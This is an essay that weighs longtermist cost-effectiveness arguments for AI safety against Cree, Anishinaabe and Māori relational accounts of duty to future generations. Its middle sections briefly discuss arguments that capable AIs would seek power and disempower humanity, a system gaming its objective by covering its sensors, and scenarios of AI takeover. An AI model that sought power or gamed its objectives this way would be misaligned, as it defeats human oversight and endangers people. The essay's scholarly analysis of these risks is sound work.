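By Bostrom's star count, every second's delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than 10^13 lives, even without simulated minds. He nevertheless concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is as much as would be gained by raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point. Because the real future could be longer still, he says that a single percentage point of risk reduction is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile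 if it cut existential risk by one in a hundred million.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, counting future people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that to 1,400 years, but with a probability x of killing everyone at launch. On these assumptions, launching at once is better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so a risk of up to 97 per cent is acceptable. If the launch can wait while safety research continues, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

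Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus on the living very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work and repeats his 2003 result in a footnote, so he isn't retracting it. But Bostrom's two papers show how much the argument depends on future people. When they are counted, a small gain in safety can justify millions of years of delay, but when only the living are counted, waiting even a decade is often too long because so many of them would die in the meantime.

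### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten, and from all causes together at one in six. A year later Greaves and MacAskill took expert opinion to imply a risk of 1 to 10 per cent, but used 0.1 per cent to be conservative. One of their sources was a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 per cent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and again got a median of 5 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic, and argued in a 2025 book that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

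These are opinions, and the median barely moved during years when the technology changed enormously. Perhaps the researchers had already expected this progress, but it is at least as likely that they had little evidence for their estimates.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad disputes one of the main arguments behind such estimates, which is that because power helps with almost any goal, capable AIs will seek it and end up disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that agents don't pursue everything that would help them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument works only if AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

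Showing that AIs are often misaligned doesn't close the gap, because misalignment can be harmless, as it would be in an AI that slightly overvalued green tea. Researchers have documented odder failures, such as a system that learned to put a bucket over its head so it could no longer see any dry tomatoes. Thorstad objects that many of the examples come from very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he admits is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right reasons. He argues that the theorems about power-seeking also fall short of the strong claim. Most of them build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

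The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence, because a chatbot's response to a monstrous plan is a poor guide to what an agent would do over months of unsupervised work. The distinction between finding power useful and seizing it whatever the consequences is harder to dismiss. Still, even if an argument fails to prove its conclusion, the conclusion may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, which is all that Greaves and MacAskill's calculation requires. The criticism also doesn't apply to their scenario of an authoritarian leader, who needs an obedient AI rather than a power-hungry one.

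### Can anyone foresee effects so far off?

A trip to the shops changes who meets whom, and so eventually who is born. Nobody can tell whether the results centuries later will be good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the unknown effects of trivial choices cancel out, since good and bad surprises are equally likely. They argue that funding AI safety is different because it aims at a particular result, and that it would be too pessimistic to think such funding is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

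It can be harder than that to tell whether an intervention will help or harm. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that Ord and others oppose research on deflecting asteroids because the same technology could steer one towards the Earth. Two of the AI safety research groups that Greaves and MacAskill name are part of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the systems in question. MacDonald's question about sponsors who fund a technology they call dangerous is a fair one here. Safety work could do net harm if it makes AI more useful and so brings the dangerous systems sooner.

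Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that a longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have backed spreading Christianity by violence. They answer that a person can only act on the information available at the time. This clears the medieval longtermist of irrationality, but the people converted by force would still have been harmed.

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, turns the worry into a calculation. Longtermists need to know that a choice today will make a valuable state of the world more likely at some distant date. That is harder than predicting an effect nobody has reason to care about, such as where the photons from a laser pointed at the sky tonight will be in a billion years. In Tarsney's model, the choice's influence on the valuable state shrinks as the date gets further away.

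He then compares a future in which humanity spreads through space, so that the value at stake grows with the cube of time, with one in which humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. Longtermism holds up well for someone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends heavily on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

### When tiny probabilities decide

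Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires such gambles. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

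They reply partly with a result from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It concerns a long series of gambles that starts with a sure benefit and ends with the fanatical bet, where each gamble offers a slightly lower chance of a much bigger prize than the last. Anyone with consistent preferences who refuses the fanatical bet must, at some point in the series, refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much bigger the prize. That looks unreasonable too, so every theory has an implication here that is hard to accept.

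A simpler reply is that the probabilities aren't so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. They estimate that a private donor's $10,000 gift might cut it by one in ten billion, and they admit that few everyday decisions depend on a chance that small. The objection is therefore stronger against individual giving than against government action, provided the one-in-100,000 estimate is roughly right.

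### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants longtermists nearly all their moral assumptions but disputes their arithmetic. If every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, not far above Ord's estimate of one in six, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of one century.

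If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it secures this century and a chance at all the later ones, worth v/r in total. When we multiply the two, r cancels and leaves f × v. Halving this century's risk, whether from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1, is therefore worth half a century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

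Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a claim in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or 10^16 lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. But to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million. A cut that sounds tiny would therefore require an enormous fall in risk that lasted for ten million centuries.

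He also reworks the study behind the pandemic row in the table. If the total risk from all dangers is 20 per cent a century, one of the study's cost estimates rises from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. If the total risk is 1 per cent a century, the original estimate stands.

The same correction applies to the AI calculation. With ten billion lives a century and a constant risk of 20 per cent, the lives at stake fall from 10^14 to 50 billion. A hundred dollars then saves 0.05 lives, which is twice as many as bed nets would save, instead of 4,000 times as many. Someone who attributes half of the 20 per cent to AI, and still thinks $1 billion would avert 1 per cent of those catastrophes, gets 5 lives per hundred dollars. So AI work can save more lives per dollar than bed nets even without an astronomical future, though modest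 errors in the inputs could erase the twofold advantage.

Longtermists usually reply that the danger will pass. They argue that humanity is in a "time of perils", powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. Thorstad calculates that if the 20 per cent risk lasts for only two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the risk drops to 0.01 per cent, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the perils last for 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of one century, whichever of these levels the risk then drops to. He finds little reason to expect such a quick and lasting fall, because future technology will probably be more powerful than ours.

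*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity won't last a billion years, and that even a constant risk might be well below 0.1 per cent a year. The important reply for AI, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote, is that superintelligence might itself end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If that is right, safe AI could be worth almost as much as the early longtermists thought. Nobody has good evidence either way, and Greaves and MacAskill fear that same kind of authority in the hands of an authoritarian leader.

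### People who would never exist

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these person-affecting views, failing to create happy people wrongs no one, so extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the trillions who never live have lost nothing. Bostrom worked out in 2003 that, on such a view and leaving aside any chance of radical life extension, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people, a disaster comparable to world poverty and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

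Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI risk is different because people could still exist in the future after a bad outcome. A dictator or a ruling AI might maintain a huge population to serve its purposes, and this future would then differ from a better one in how well people's lives go. Strict person-affecting views rule out even this comparison, since different people would exist in each future (the non-identity problem). Greaves and MacAskill find that implausible and point out that similar reasoning would remove most of the case for acting on climate change.

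Their answer works well in the case of a dictator with billions of human subjects, but it gives an odd result for an AI takeover, after which the population might consist almost entirely of AIs. Greaves and MacAskill think AIs may matter morally as much as humans do. If so, the long-run loss would depend on how badly the AIs' lives went. If the AIs flourished, someone who simply adds up welfare would have little reason to regret humanity's absence, a conclusion that most people who worry about loss of control would find absurd.

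### Does the view license harm?

In two 2021 essays, for Aeon and Current Affairs, Torres argued that longtermism teaches people to care little about any suffering short of an existential catastrophe, and that it could be used to justify harming people now. Torres cited Bostrom's line that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. That sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Bostrom was working out what their view implies. Torres also cited a passage in Beckstead's doctoral thesis suggesting that saving a life in a rich country may do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country. Beckstead had added "all else being equal", and at the time he was giving thousands of dollars to global poverty charities from his income as a graduate student.

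These corrections are fair to the two men, but they don't settle what the theory implies. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, one more person dies of malaria for every $4,000 that goes to AI safety instead of bed nets. Strong longtermists accept this. They reply that any choice between causes leaves someone without help, and that distant people are just as real. That is a good answer if the calculation is right, but if the 0.1 per cent or the 1 per cent figure is badly wrong, people will have died because of a mistake.

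Torres's more serious charge is that the view could excuse doing harm, as well as failing to prevent it. Greaves and MacAskill ask in a footnote whether longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution led to liberal democracy. They answer that it would not, because prohibitions on atrocities are absolute or almost absolute, and there is nearly always another way to achieve similar long-term good. Their argument that people ought to act on strong longtermism applies only where the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the action breaks no serious prohibition.

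That answers Torres for a longtermist who accepts those prohibitions. But the prohibitions come from outside the expected-value calculation. With 10^24 lives at stake, cutting the risk by one in a trillion saves a trillion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. A longtermist who treated the prohibitions as another factor to weigh would find almost nothing forbidden.

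## To whom does each tradition say we are responsible?

The calculations behind longtermism are impartial. They give every life the same weight, whether it belongs to your grandchild or to a stranger on a distant planet that people have yet to reach. People have a claim on you because their lives can go well or badly, even if they have no other connection to you. For the Cree, Anishinaabe and Māori thinkers below, responsibility starts from relationships, and different relationships carry different duties. This view is partial, meaning it allows or even requires people to do more for some than for others.

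The two traditions partly overlap. MacAskill allows that family ties and debts of gratitude give people extra reasons to help those close to them, and Watene counts every human being as a relative. Their disagreement becomes clear when claims compete or when the people concerned don't exist yet.

### Relational accountability

Relational accountability is the duty to answer for one's conduct to everyone and everything one is related to, including ancestors, descendants, land and other beings. Its best-known account is *Research Is Ceremony* (2008), in which Shawn Wilson, a scholar from the Opaskwayak Cree Nation in northern Manitoba, describes an approach to research shared by Indigenous scholars in Canada and Australia. It holds that relationships are reality, not just something that shapes it. Researchers must therefore answer to everyone and everything involved for their choice of topics,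 methods, analysis and presentation.

In a 2022 University of Ottawa lecture, *Building Relationships with Indigenous Knowledge*, Wilson asked his audience to imagine two points of light joined by a thread, then to add more points, each tied to all the others, until the threads hid the points. He used this image to describe what the world consists of. He also pointed to Cree kinship words. Cree has words for "my grandmother" (*nôhkom*) and "your grandmother" (*kôhkom*), but none for a grandmother who is nobody's in particular. Great-grandparents and great-grandchildren call each other by the same word, *chapan*. Many other languages also have kinship words that must specify whose relative is meant, so the grammar illustrates his view but doesn't prove it.

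Wilson compares the duty to having a child. Once you build a relationship, you become accountable to it. This is clear enough for a parent or a researcher but harder to apply to everyone else. If everything is related, having a relationship can't by itself explain why you owe more to one person than to another. That depends on the kind of relationship, and people have to work it out case by case.

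Reo (2019), in *Inawendiwin and Relational Accountability in Anishnaabeg Studies*, admits that it is not always clear to whom a researcher is accountable. Reo is Anishinaabe, but he still misjudged this when he spent more than a year planning a project with tribal staff he knew well. He assumed that he had the community's approval, but he had never asked the Tribal Council, and its members took him aside to tell him so. He also thinks that plants and animals have a right to a consent process. At a workshop on an invasive cattail, a wetland plant, his group held ceremonies partly to explain their intentions to the cattail and ask its permission. An outsider can't check whether the cattail agreed, but the practice visibly makes people state their purpose and pause before they take anything.

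*Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues, January 2026) shows what the principle adds to ordinary research ethics. The paper examines how technology helps and hinders the search for missing and murdered Indigenous people in North America. Official records are poor. One Indigenous health institute counted 5,712 cases in the United States, of which federal databases held 116. The researchers collected 123,029 web pages, used a language model to help sort them, and analysed 140.

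The researchers' university classed the project as research without human subjects, so the usual protections for participants didn't apply, but the researchers took on obligations anyway. They presented their plan to a state task force and on a reservation, where members gave them feedback, and a Native women's organisation invited them to run two training sessions. They chose not to interview families, because earlier inquiries by outsiders had done harm. They also promised advocates an editable spreadsheet of the pages, so that advocates can add stories themselves.

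These are real commitments, but the paper is the researchers' own account of their conduct, which Reo would leave the communities to judge. The families whose stories are in the dataset never agreed to be included, although the pages were already public. Gupta and colleagues recommend that Indigenous peoples control their own data, but they also plan to release the dataset openly, and those two aims could easily conflict.

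Wilson argues in *What is an Indigenist Research Paradigm?* that anyone, Indigenous or not, may use an Indigenist approach, just as a person needn't be female to be a feminist. He adds that being Indigenous doesn't by itself make someone's research Indigenist.

### Whakapapa and kaitiakitanga

*Whakapapa* literally means "to place in layers". In *Indigenous philosophy and intergenerational justice*, Watene describes layers that reach back to the origins of the universe and forward as far as anyone can imagine. The relatives in these layers include animals, plants, land, waterways, knowledge and practices. Whakapapa records separations as well as connections, so calling a river a relative does not equate it with a cousin. Watene judges an action by whether it strengthens or damages the relationships it affects.

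Kaitiakitanga is the Māori practice of guardianship over what has been inherited and will be passed on. Watene treats it as a set of responsibilities that particular communities carry out, using local knowledge they must also teach to the young. One tool is the *rāhui*, a temporary ban on entering a place or harvesting from it. When a disease began killing kauri trees in the Waitākere forest, the Te Kawerau ā Maki people used a rāhui to keep visitors out, so people gave up access to the forest for the sake of the trees and future generations.

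The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a common doubt about whether people whose lives don't overlap can owe each other justice, since they can't cooperate or exchange anything. Watene answers with a Pacific saying that people walk forwards into the past and backwards into the future. The living face their ancestors, whose hopes they carry, and one day their descendants will face them. Our descendants depend on us, but we also depend on them, because only they can carry out what we hope for and decide how to remember us.

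This creates a kind of mutual dependence, but an unequal one. A bad reputation can't hurt the dead the way a poisoned river hurts the living, and a generation that didn't care how it was remembered would have little to fear.

### What Winter says the standard theories leave out

Winter (2017), in *The Paralysis of Intergenerational Justice*, argues that Western theories of justice between generations can't accommodate what Māori and Aboriginal Australian peoples owe. Some of these theories start from contracts, others from human rights or the capabilities people need to live well. Winter, who has Ngāti Kahungunu ancestry, thinks most of them focus on individuals rather than peoples, value land and other beings mainly for their use to humans, and address only the future, leaving out ancestors.

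Her main New Zealand case is a dispute over oil exploration in the Raukumara Basin, off the East Cape of the North Island. Part of the basin lies in the traditional territory of Te Whānau-ā-Apanui, a Māori *iwi*, or tribe. When the government invited bids to explore the basin in 2008, the ministry wrote to 69 Māori groups and gave them 20 working days to respond. They could ask the ministry to exclude particular sites, such as burial grounds, but they had no clear way to object to drilling itself. Apanui's lawyer, Dayle Takitimu, asked the ministry to wait until the iwi and the government had finished separate negotiations over the foreshore and seabed. The ministry went ahead, and Apanui stopped replying.

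The only bidder, the Brazilian company Petrobras, received a five-year permit in June 2010. When it began work the next year, Apanui and Greenpeace blockaded it with a flotilla for 42 days. The government sent in the navy, and the skipper of Apanui's fishing boat was arrested. The two groups then took the energy minister to court.

In an affidavit explaining Apanui's position, Rikirangi Gage, the chief executive of the iwi's tribal authority, described the land, the sea and everything in them as one family, in which people are the younger relatives. He said that as guardians, Apanui must hand the territory on in a better state than they received it, and that government ownership of the seabed doesn't release them from that duty. He also had practical worries, because the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico was recent, poorer members of the iwi relied on seafood, and the iwi's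 standing among other iwi depended on being able to feed guests.

The judge rejected the claim in 2012. He held that the Crown owned the petroleum and that the minister had followed the required procedure. By design, the law left environmental protection to other agencies, which would consider it only after the minister had granted a permit. An appeal failed in 2013, after Petrobras had left New Zealand.

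Winter argues that the two sides misunderstood each other because they held different philosophies, and the documents largely support her. The consultation could take account of a cemetery but not a duty to the whole sea. It's less clear that theories of justice were to blame, because a 1937 law gave the Crown the petroleum and would probably have decided the case whatever philosophers had written. The judge also refused to fault the Crown for overlooking concerns that nobody had raised in the consultation. Winter responds that Māori had been explaining their relationship to land and sea for over 150 years.

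On Gage's account, it would have been wrong for Apanui, as guardians, to stand by while others drilled, even if no oil ever leaked. An economist or a longtermist could have counted the risk of a spill without any Māori philosophy, but would not have counted this failure of guardianship.

### The non-identity problem

Winter exists because her father, an engineer, was moonlighting as a radio newsreader on the night her mother happened to play the piano at the same station. If he had stayed home, someone else might have been born, but she would not have been. The British philosopher Derek Parfit explored the implications of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

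Suppose a government allows a cheap way of burying toxic waste, which will leak in 150 years and make many people ill. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. After 150 years, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a safer policy. If the people who fall ill still have lives worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because the alternative for each of them was never to exist. It is then unclear whom the policy has harmed.

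Parfit thought the burial was wrong and wanted a theory that explained why. Most longtermists explain it by comparing whole outcomes. They hold that a future with healthy people is better than one with sick people, whoever those people turn out to be, so they don't need to identify a victim. The problem is mainly one for people who think that wronging someone means making a particular individual worse off.

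A duty to a lineage or a people isn't owed to particular descendants, so it doesn't depend on which individuals are born. Te Whānau-ā-Apanui exists now and would exist in a century with or without an oil spill, even though the spill would change which individuals belonged to it. If the spill ruined the fishery, that same people would be worse off. The same sea would be dirty, and the same ancestors' hopes would fail. On a relational view, then, at least three parties with a claim on us (the people, the sea and the ancestors) keep their identity whatever we choose.

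Winter instead attacks Parfit's assumptions about time and the self. She says that she is at once a descendant, a living person and a future ancestor, and that once the boundaries of the "I" dissolve, which individual gets born no longer matters. That may be a truer account of a life, but it's a risky basis for a theory of justice. If generations aren't really separate, a gain to one can seem to make up for a loss to another, and critics attack longtermism for allowing that kind of trade. The argument from a continuing people is safer because it lets individuals stay separate.

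This argument has limits, though. An individualist will ask how a people can be worse off if none of its members is. One reply is that a people can lose things no single member owns, such as a language, a territory or the power to govern itself. But a duty to the people might give no reason to object to a policy that made future members sicker while the people as a whole grew larger and stronger. Peoples also split, merge and disappear, so over a long enough period our choices affect which peoples exist as well as which persons do. The argument is strong over seven generations, but over a million years it would need a people that lasted that long, and there may not be one. A duty to humanity as a whole would hold for longer, but it is much closer to longtermism.

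Edward Page, a political theorist whom Winter discusses, offers another way around the problem. He suggests that people who have inherited benefits from earlier generations owe a similar inheritance to later ones. This duty comes from what people have received, so it doesn't depend on who the later people are. Winter welcomes the attention to ancestors but objects that Page protects nature only for the sake of human beings.

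Another weakness of his account is that if people owe only as much as they received, those who inherit a damaged river owe little to anyone. Watene's *Kaitiakitanga and Climate Change*, on the Blog of the APA, describes how the British destroyed the coastal home of her community, Ngāti Manu, in 1845 and drove them inland to the Taumārere river, now one of the most polluted in New Zealand. Under kaitiakitanga, Ngāti Manu still have to restore the river. That is better for their descendants, but it leaves much of the work to the people who did least of the damage.

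### Does kinship give a reason to create more people?

Longtermists who add up welfare believe that an extra happy life makes the world better, and that a future with 10^24 people is therefore vastly better than one with 10^14. None of the Indigenous thinkers discussed here draws that conclusion, and their premises don't seem to lead to it. Continuing a lineage requires a next generation, but not a larger one. Lyons's image of faces waiting under the ground could suggest that the unborn lose something if nobody bears them, but he uses it to tell leaders how to treat the people who will be born, not to ask for more births. If rivers and fish are also relatives, a growing human population can wrong them.

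Kinship gives a people reasons to continue, and sometimes to recover its numbers. Gupta and colleagues report that the US Indian Health Service sterilised thousands of Indigenous women in the 1960s and 1970s, often without proper consent. A people harmed in this way might well hope for many children as a way of undoing the wrong. That hope would not show that extra lives are valuable in general, and it couldn't oblige any particular woman to have a child, since the wrong was taking that choice away from women.

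On human extinction, the kinship view falls between the positions that philosophers usually defend. A relational thinker can object that extinction would break the line of descent and betray the ancestors, without counting the trillions of people who might have lived. A strict person-affecting view doesn't allow that objection. But some of our nonhuman relatives might be better off without us. Gage said in his affidavit that the beings of the natural world "manage themselves quite happily without the intervention of man", though he was criticising the phrase "resource management", not welcoming human extinction. Anyone who believes forests and oceans have claims of their own has to accept that those claims won't always favour humans.

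### Strangers and digital minds

Watene's whakapapa includes all human beings, so strangers are part of it too. Hospitality creates a similar connection locally. Apanui's standing depends partly on how well they feed people who don't belong to the iwi, so this duty to outsiders is part of who they are. Winter also extends ancestry, counting Euclid and Marie Curie among her "non-kin ancestors" because she has inherited their discoveries. Concern for the unborn can likewise reach beyond one's own descendants. In *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, Nyamudo (2026) uses Ubuntu, an ethic common in southern Africa, to defend the worth of people not yet born, and asks what the poor as well as the state owe them.

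These accounts lack a way to decide how much a stranger should get when a relative needs the same thing. For a longtermist, the amounts are at least clear in principle, because every life counts equally.

The two approaches treat digital minds differently. For someone who counts welfare impartially, a machine has a claim only if it can feel. If it can, its claim could equal a person's, and 10^45 such minds could outweigh everyone now alive. Kinship doesn't depend on the ability to feel. New Zealand Geographic's *Uncle Tangaroa and the mokopuna* describes whakapapa as extending into the inanimate world, so a computer made of minerals might have a place in it. Wilson told his University of Ottawa audience that knowledge is sentient because people have given it life by entering into a relationship with it. He was talking about stories and ideas, but his reasoning doesn't obviously exclude software.

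Counting an AI system as a relative wouldn't settle what anyone owed it. Rivers can be relatives too, and nobody concludes that a river's length gives it priority over a village. If a conscious AI system made a million copies of itself, an impartial count would have to add a million lives. A relational thinker could treat the copies as one relationship with one set of duties, some of which the system would owe to us. That would avoid the absurd result that whoever runs the most copies prevails in every dispute. But if each copy could suffer, this approach would also ignore nearly all the suffering. Some Indigenous thinkers have asked whether people should treat machines as kin, and they don't all agree.

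### Do relational duties fade with distance?

The standard objection to partial ethics is that it benefits people with many relatives, or powerful ones, and leaves out everyone else. Distance in time makes this worse, because most people care about their grandchildren but hardly think about anyone 500 years away. Wilson himself likes counting the seven generations with the living in the middle, because that count stops at relatives people can meet.

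A person born seven generations from now will have up to 128 ancestors in our generation, most of whom will never meet, so anyone who plans for their own descendants is also planning for many other people's. If populations keep mixing, each of us will probably be an ancestor of either everyone or no one alive several thousand years from now. Over the timescales that interest longtermists, a duty to descendants is therefore very nearly a duty to everybody, though people may not be able to feel it as kinship.

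Whyte's definition also makes explicit that kinship need not rest on descent. Many advocates for missing and murdered Indigenous people prefer the word "relatives". Gupta and colleagues report that one of them, Jodi Voice Yellowfish, told an interviewer about a gathering where everyone doing the work called each other relatives. Parker's text of the Great Law lets clans adopt outsiders and invites other nations to shelter under the Tree of Peace, and the Tuscarora joined. The same text provides for war against a nation that refuses the peace three times, so the invitation sometimes came with pressure to accept.

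Treaties can extend relationships further if both sides keep them. In 1840, about 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which promised a partnership with the British Crown. Five years later, the British chained Ngāti Manu's chief, Pōmare II, to the mast of a warship on unfounded charges of treason and destroyed his people's homes. Watene explains in her Blog of the APA essay that in the following decades, new laws divided the tribes' common land into individual titles that settlers could easily buy.

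A longtermist will object that extending kinship depends on the goodwill of people who already have power. It also usually requires another party who can accept the offer, or complain if the partner breaks it. People in the year 3000 can't do either, nor can a conscious machine that nobody has built yet. If their claims depend on somebody choosing to call them relatives, they may have no protection when they need it most. Impartiality gives them a claim from the start, whether or not anyone accepts them as kin.

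That is a serious advantage, but future people can't speak for themselves, so someone else has to weigh their interests. In the Raukumara case, the government said it was acting for the whole nation, and it put a price on the oil but not on Apanui's duty to the sea. The Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future*, a critical essay on MacAskill's book, warns that talk of future generations can become an excuse for delaying justice to communities already harmed by extraction and pollution. A longtermist could fairly reply that the government calculated badly and should have included climate damage and the risk of a spill. But Apanui are a small people, and their interests might be outweighed even in an honest calculation.

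One could hold that we owe everyone, however distant, some minimum, and that we owe relatives more. Watene's inclusion of all human beings suggests this view, and MacAskill's weaker form of longtermism is compatible with it. Strong longtermism is not, at least in the decisions it covers, because with 10^24 future lives at stake, even a small concern for each stranger adds up to more than any duty to kin. A relational thinker who wants to keep duties to kin from being outweighed has to deny that the claims of strangers can be added together without limit. Most people probably believe something like that already, but it is hard to say where the limit should be.

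## Does looking seven generations ahead change the case for reducing AI risk?

A council that follows the seven-generations principle looks about 175 years ahead, if a generation lasts 25 years. Greaves and MacAskill look a million years ahead even in their most cautious case. The simple arithmetic below suggests that AI risk is more than a minor concern even over the shorter period. It is only an illustration, because Lyons does not count descendants in his lecture, and Greaves and MacAskill count past the seventh generation.

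### Counting seven generations

If there are 120 million births a year, 21 billion people will be born over the next 175 years. Adding the 8.3 billion already alive gives about 29.3 billion people who have something to lose if humanity dies out. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then protect about 290 million lives in expectation.

Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that $1 billion spent carefully on AI safety and policy would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Across the 29.3 billion people within seven generations, that protects 293,000 lives at about $3,400 each. Bed nets save a life for roughly $4,000 to $5,000, so AI safety comes out slightly ahead even without counting anyone born after about 2200. With the cautious longtermist figure of 10^14 future people, the same $1 billion protects a billion lives at $1 each, and with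 the main figure of 10^24 it protects 10^19 lives.

The birth figure may be too high. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put births in 2025 at 132 million and report projections of about 135 million a year for two decades, then a slow decline. The UN (2024) expected the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick now expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report. If births averaged 80 million a year, the total would fall to about 22 billion people and the cost would rise to $4,500 a life.

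The figure of 29.3 billion assumes that the catastrophe happens immediately. If it is equally likely to happen at any point in the next 100 years, many of those people will have lived out their lives before it happens, so the average loss falls to about 24 billion people and the cost is about $4,200 a life. If people alive today are counted as the middle of the seven generations, 75 years lie ahead and the cost rises to $5,800 a life.

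Any of these changes could make bed nets more cost-effective again, so the result is best treated as a tie. The estimate of AI risk matters much more. Greaves and MacAskill used a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, whereas Ord estimated 10 per cent. If Ord is right and $1 billion still averts one catastrophe in a hundred, the cost falls to $34 a life. That assumption about spending dates from 2021, when few people worked on the problem, and another billion dollars may achieve less today. But even if it averted only one catastrophe in a thousand, the cost would be $340 a life. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate can therefore rank AI safety above bed nets without looking a million years ahead.

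### Where the verdicts part

The time horizon matters most when a reduction in risk is tiny or expensive. A one-in-a-trillion cut in extinction risk is worth 0.03 lives over seven generations, but a trillion lives on the main longtermist estimate. The last column of the table gives the highest price at which such a cut would save lives as cheaply as bed nets, which cost $4,000 per life saved.

| Who counts | People at stake | Lives saved by a one-in-a-trillion cut | Most worth paying |
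|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8.3 billion | 0.008 | $33 |
| Seven generations | 29.3 billion | 0.03 | $117 |
| Humanity on Earth for a million years | 10^14 | 100 | $400,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10^24 | 1 trillion | $4 quadrillion |

Four quadrillion dollars is roughly thirty times what the world produces in a year. A council that counted only seven generations would stop at $117, so fanaticism would be little problem for it.

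Looking only seven generations ahead would also rule out some causes that longtermists support. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for extinction risk, preventing pandemics would cost about $19 million per life saved over seven generations, and finding the remaining large asteroids would cost about $12 billion. These figures understate the benefits of both causes because they leave out every disaster short of extinction, even a pandemic that killed a billion people. Still, of the three extinction threats they consider, only AI can compete with bed nets over the shorter horizon.

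In some possible futures, the horizon hardly matters. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) models a world where the birth rate falls below replacement and never recovers. In these scenarios, only about 26 billion more people would ever be born, not many more than the 21 billion in the seven-generations sum. The horizon also matters little under Thorstad's constant 20 per cent risk per century, which leaves about 50 billion lives at stake. A longtermist would reply that neither future is certain, and that a 1 per cent chance of 10^14 people still adds a trillion to the expected total. Spears and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. They also model a recovery in which fertility begins to return to replacement level in 2125 and the population settles at about 8 billion.

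### Space, late harms and pauses

Space settlement adds almost no lives within 175 years, so a seven-generations council would ignore most of the future that Bostrom wanted to protect. But Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the Earth alone could support 10^14 digital lives a century. If those lives count, seven human generations could include more people than a million years of purely biological humanity. A seven-generation limit therefore keeps the numbers small only if we exclude digital minds from the descendants we're responsible to.

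The shorter horizon also has an arbitrary cutoff. It barely includes the leak from Parfit's buried waste, which happens after 150 years, but would exclude the same leak after 200 years.

Even a council that looked only 50 years ahead would have reason to worry about many of the dangers from AI. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes several such dangers that could lead to a global catastrophe. AI could help people with little expertise make dangerous pathogens. Automated border patrols could fire on each other by accident and start a war. AI could also find hidden nuclear launch sites, which would make a first strike more tempting.

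The council would underrate the danger of a tyranny that AI makes permanent, an example of what Clarke and Whittlestone call lock-in. Because it looks only seven generations ahead, it would judge a regime that lasts 175 years to be as bad as one that lasts a million. It would therefore spend nothing extra to make sure that a tyranny could end after that.

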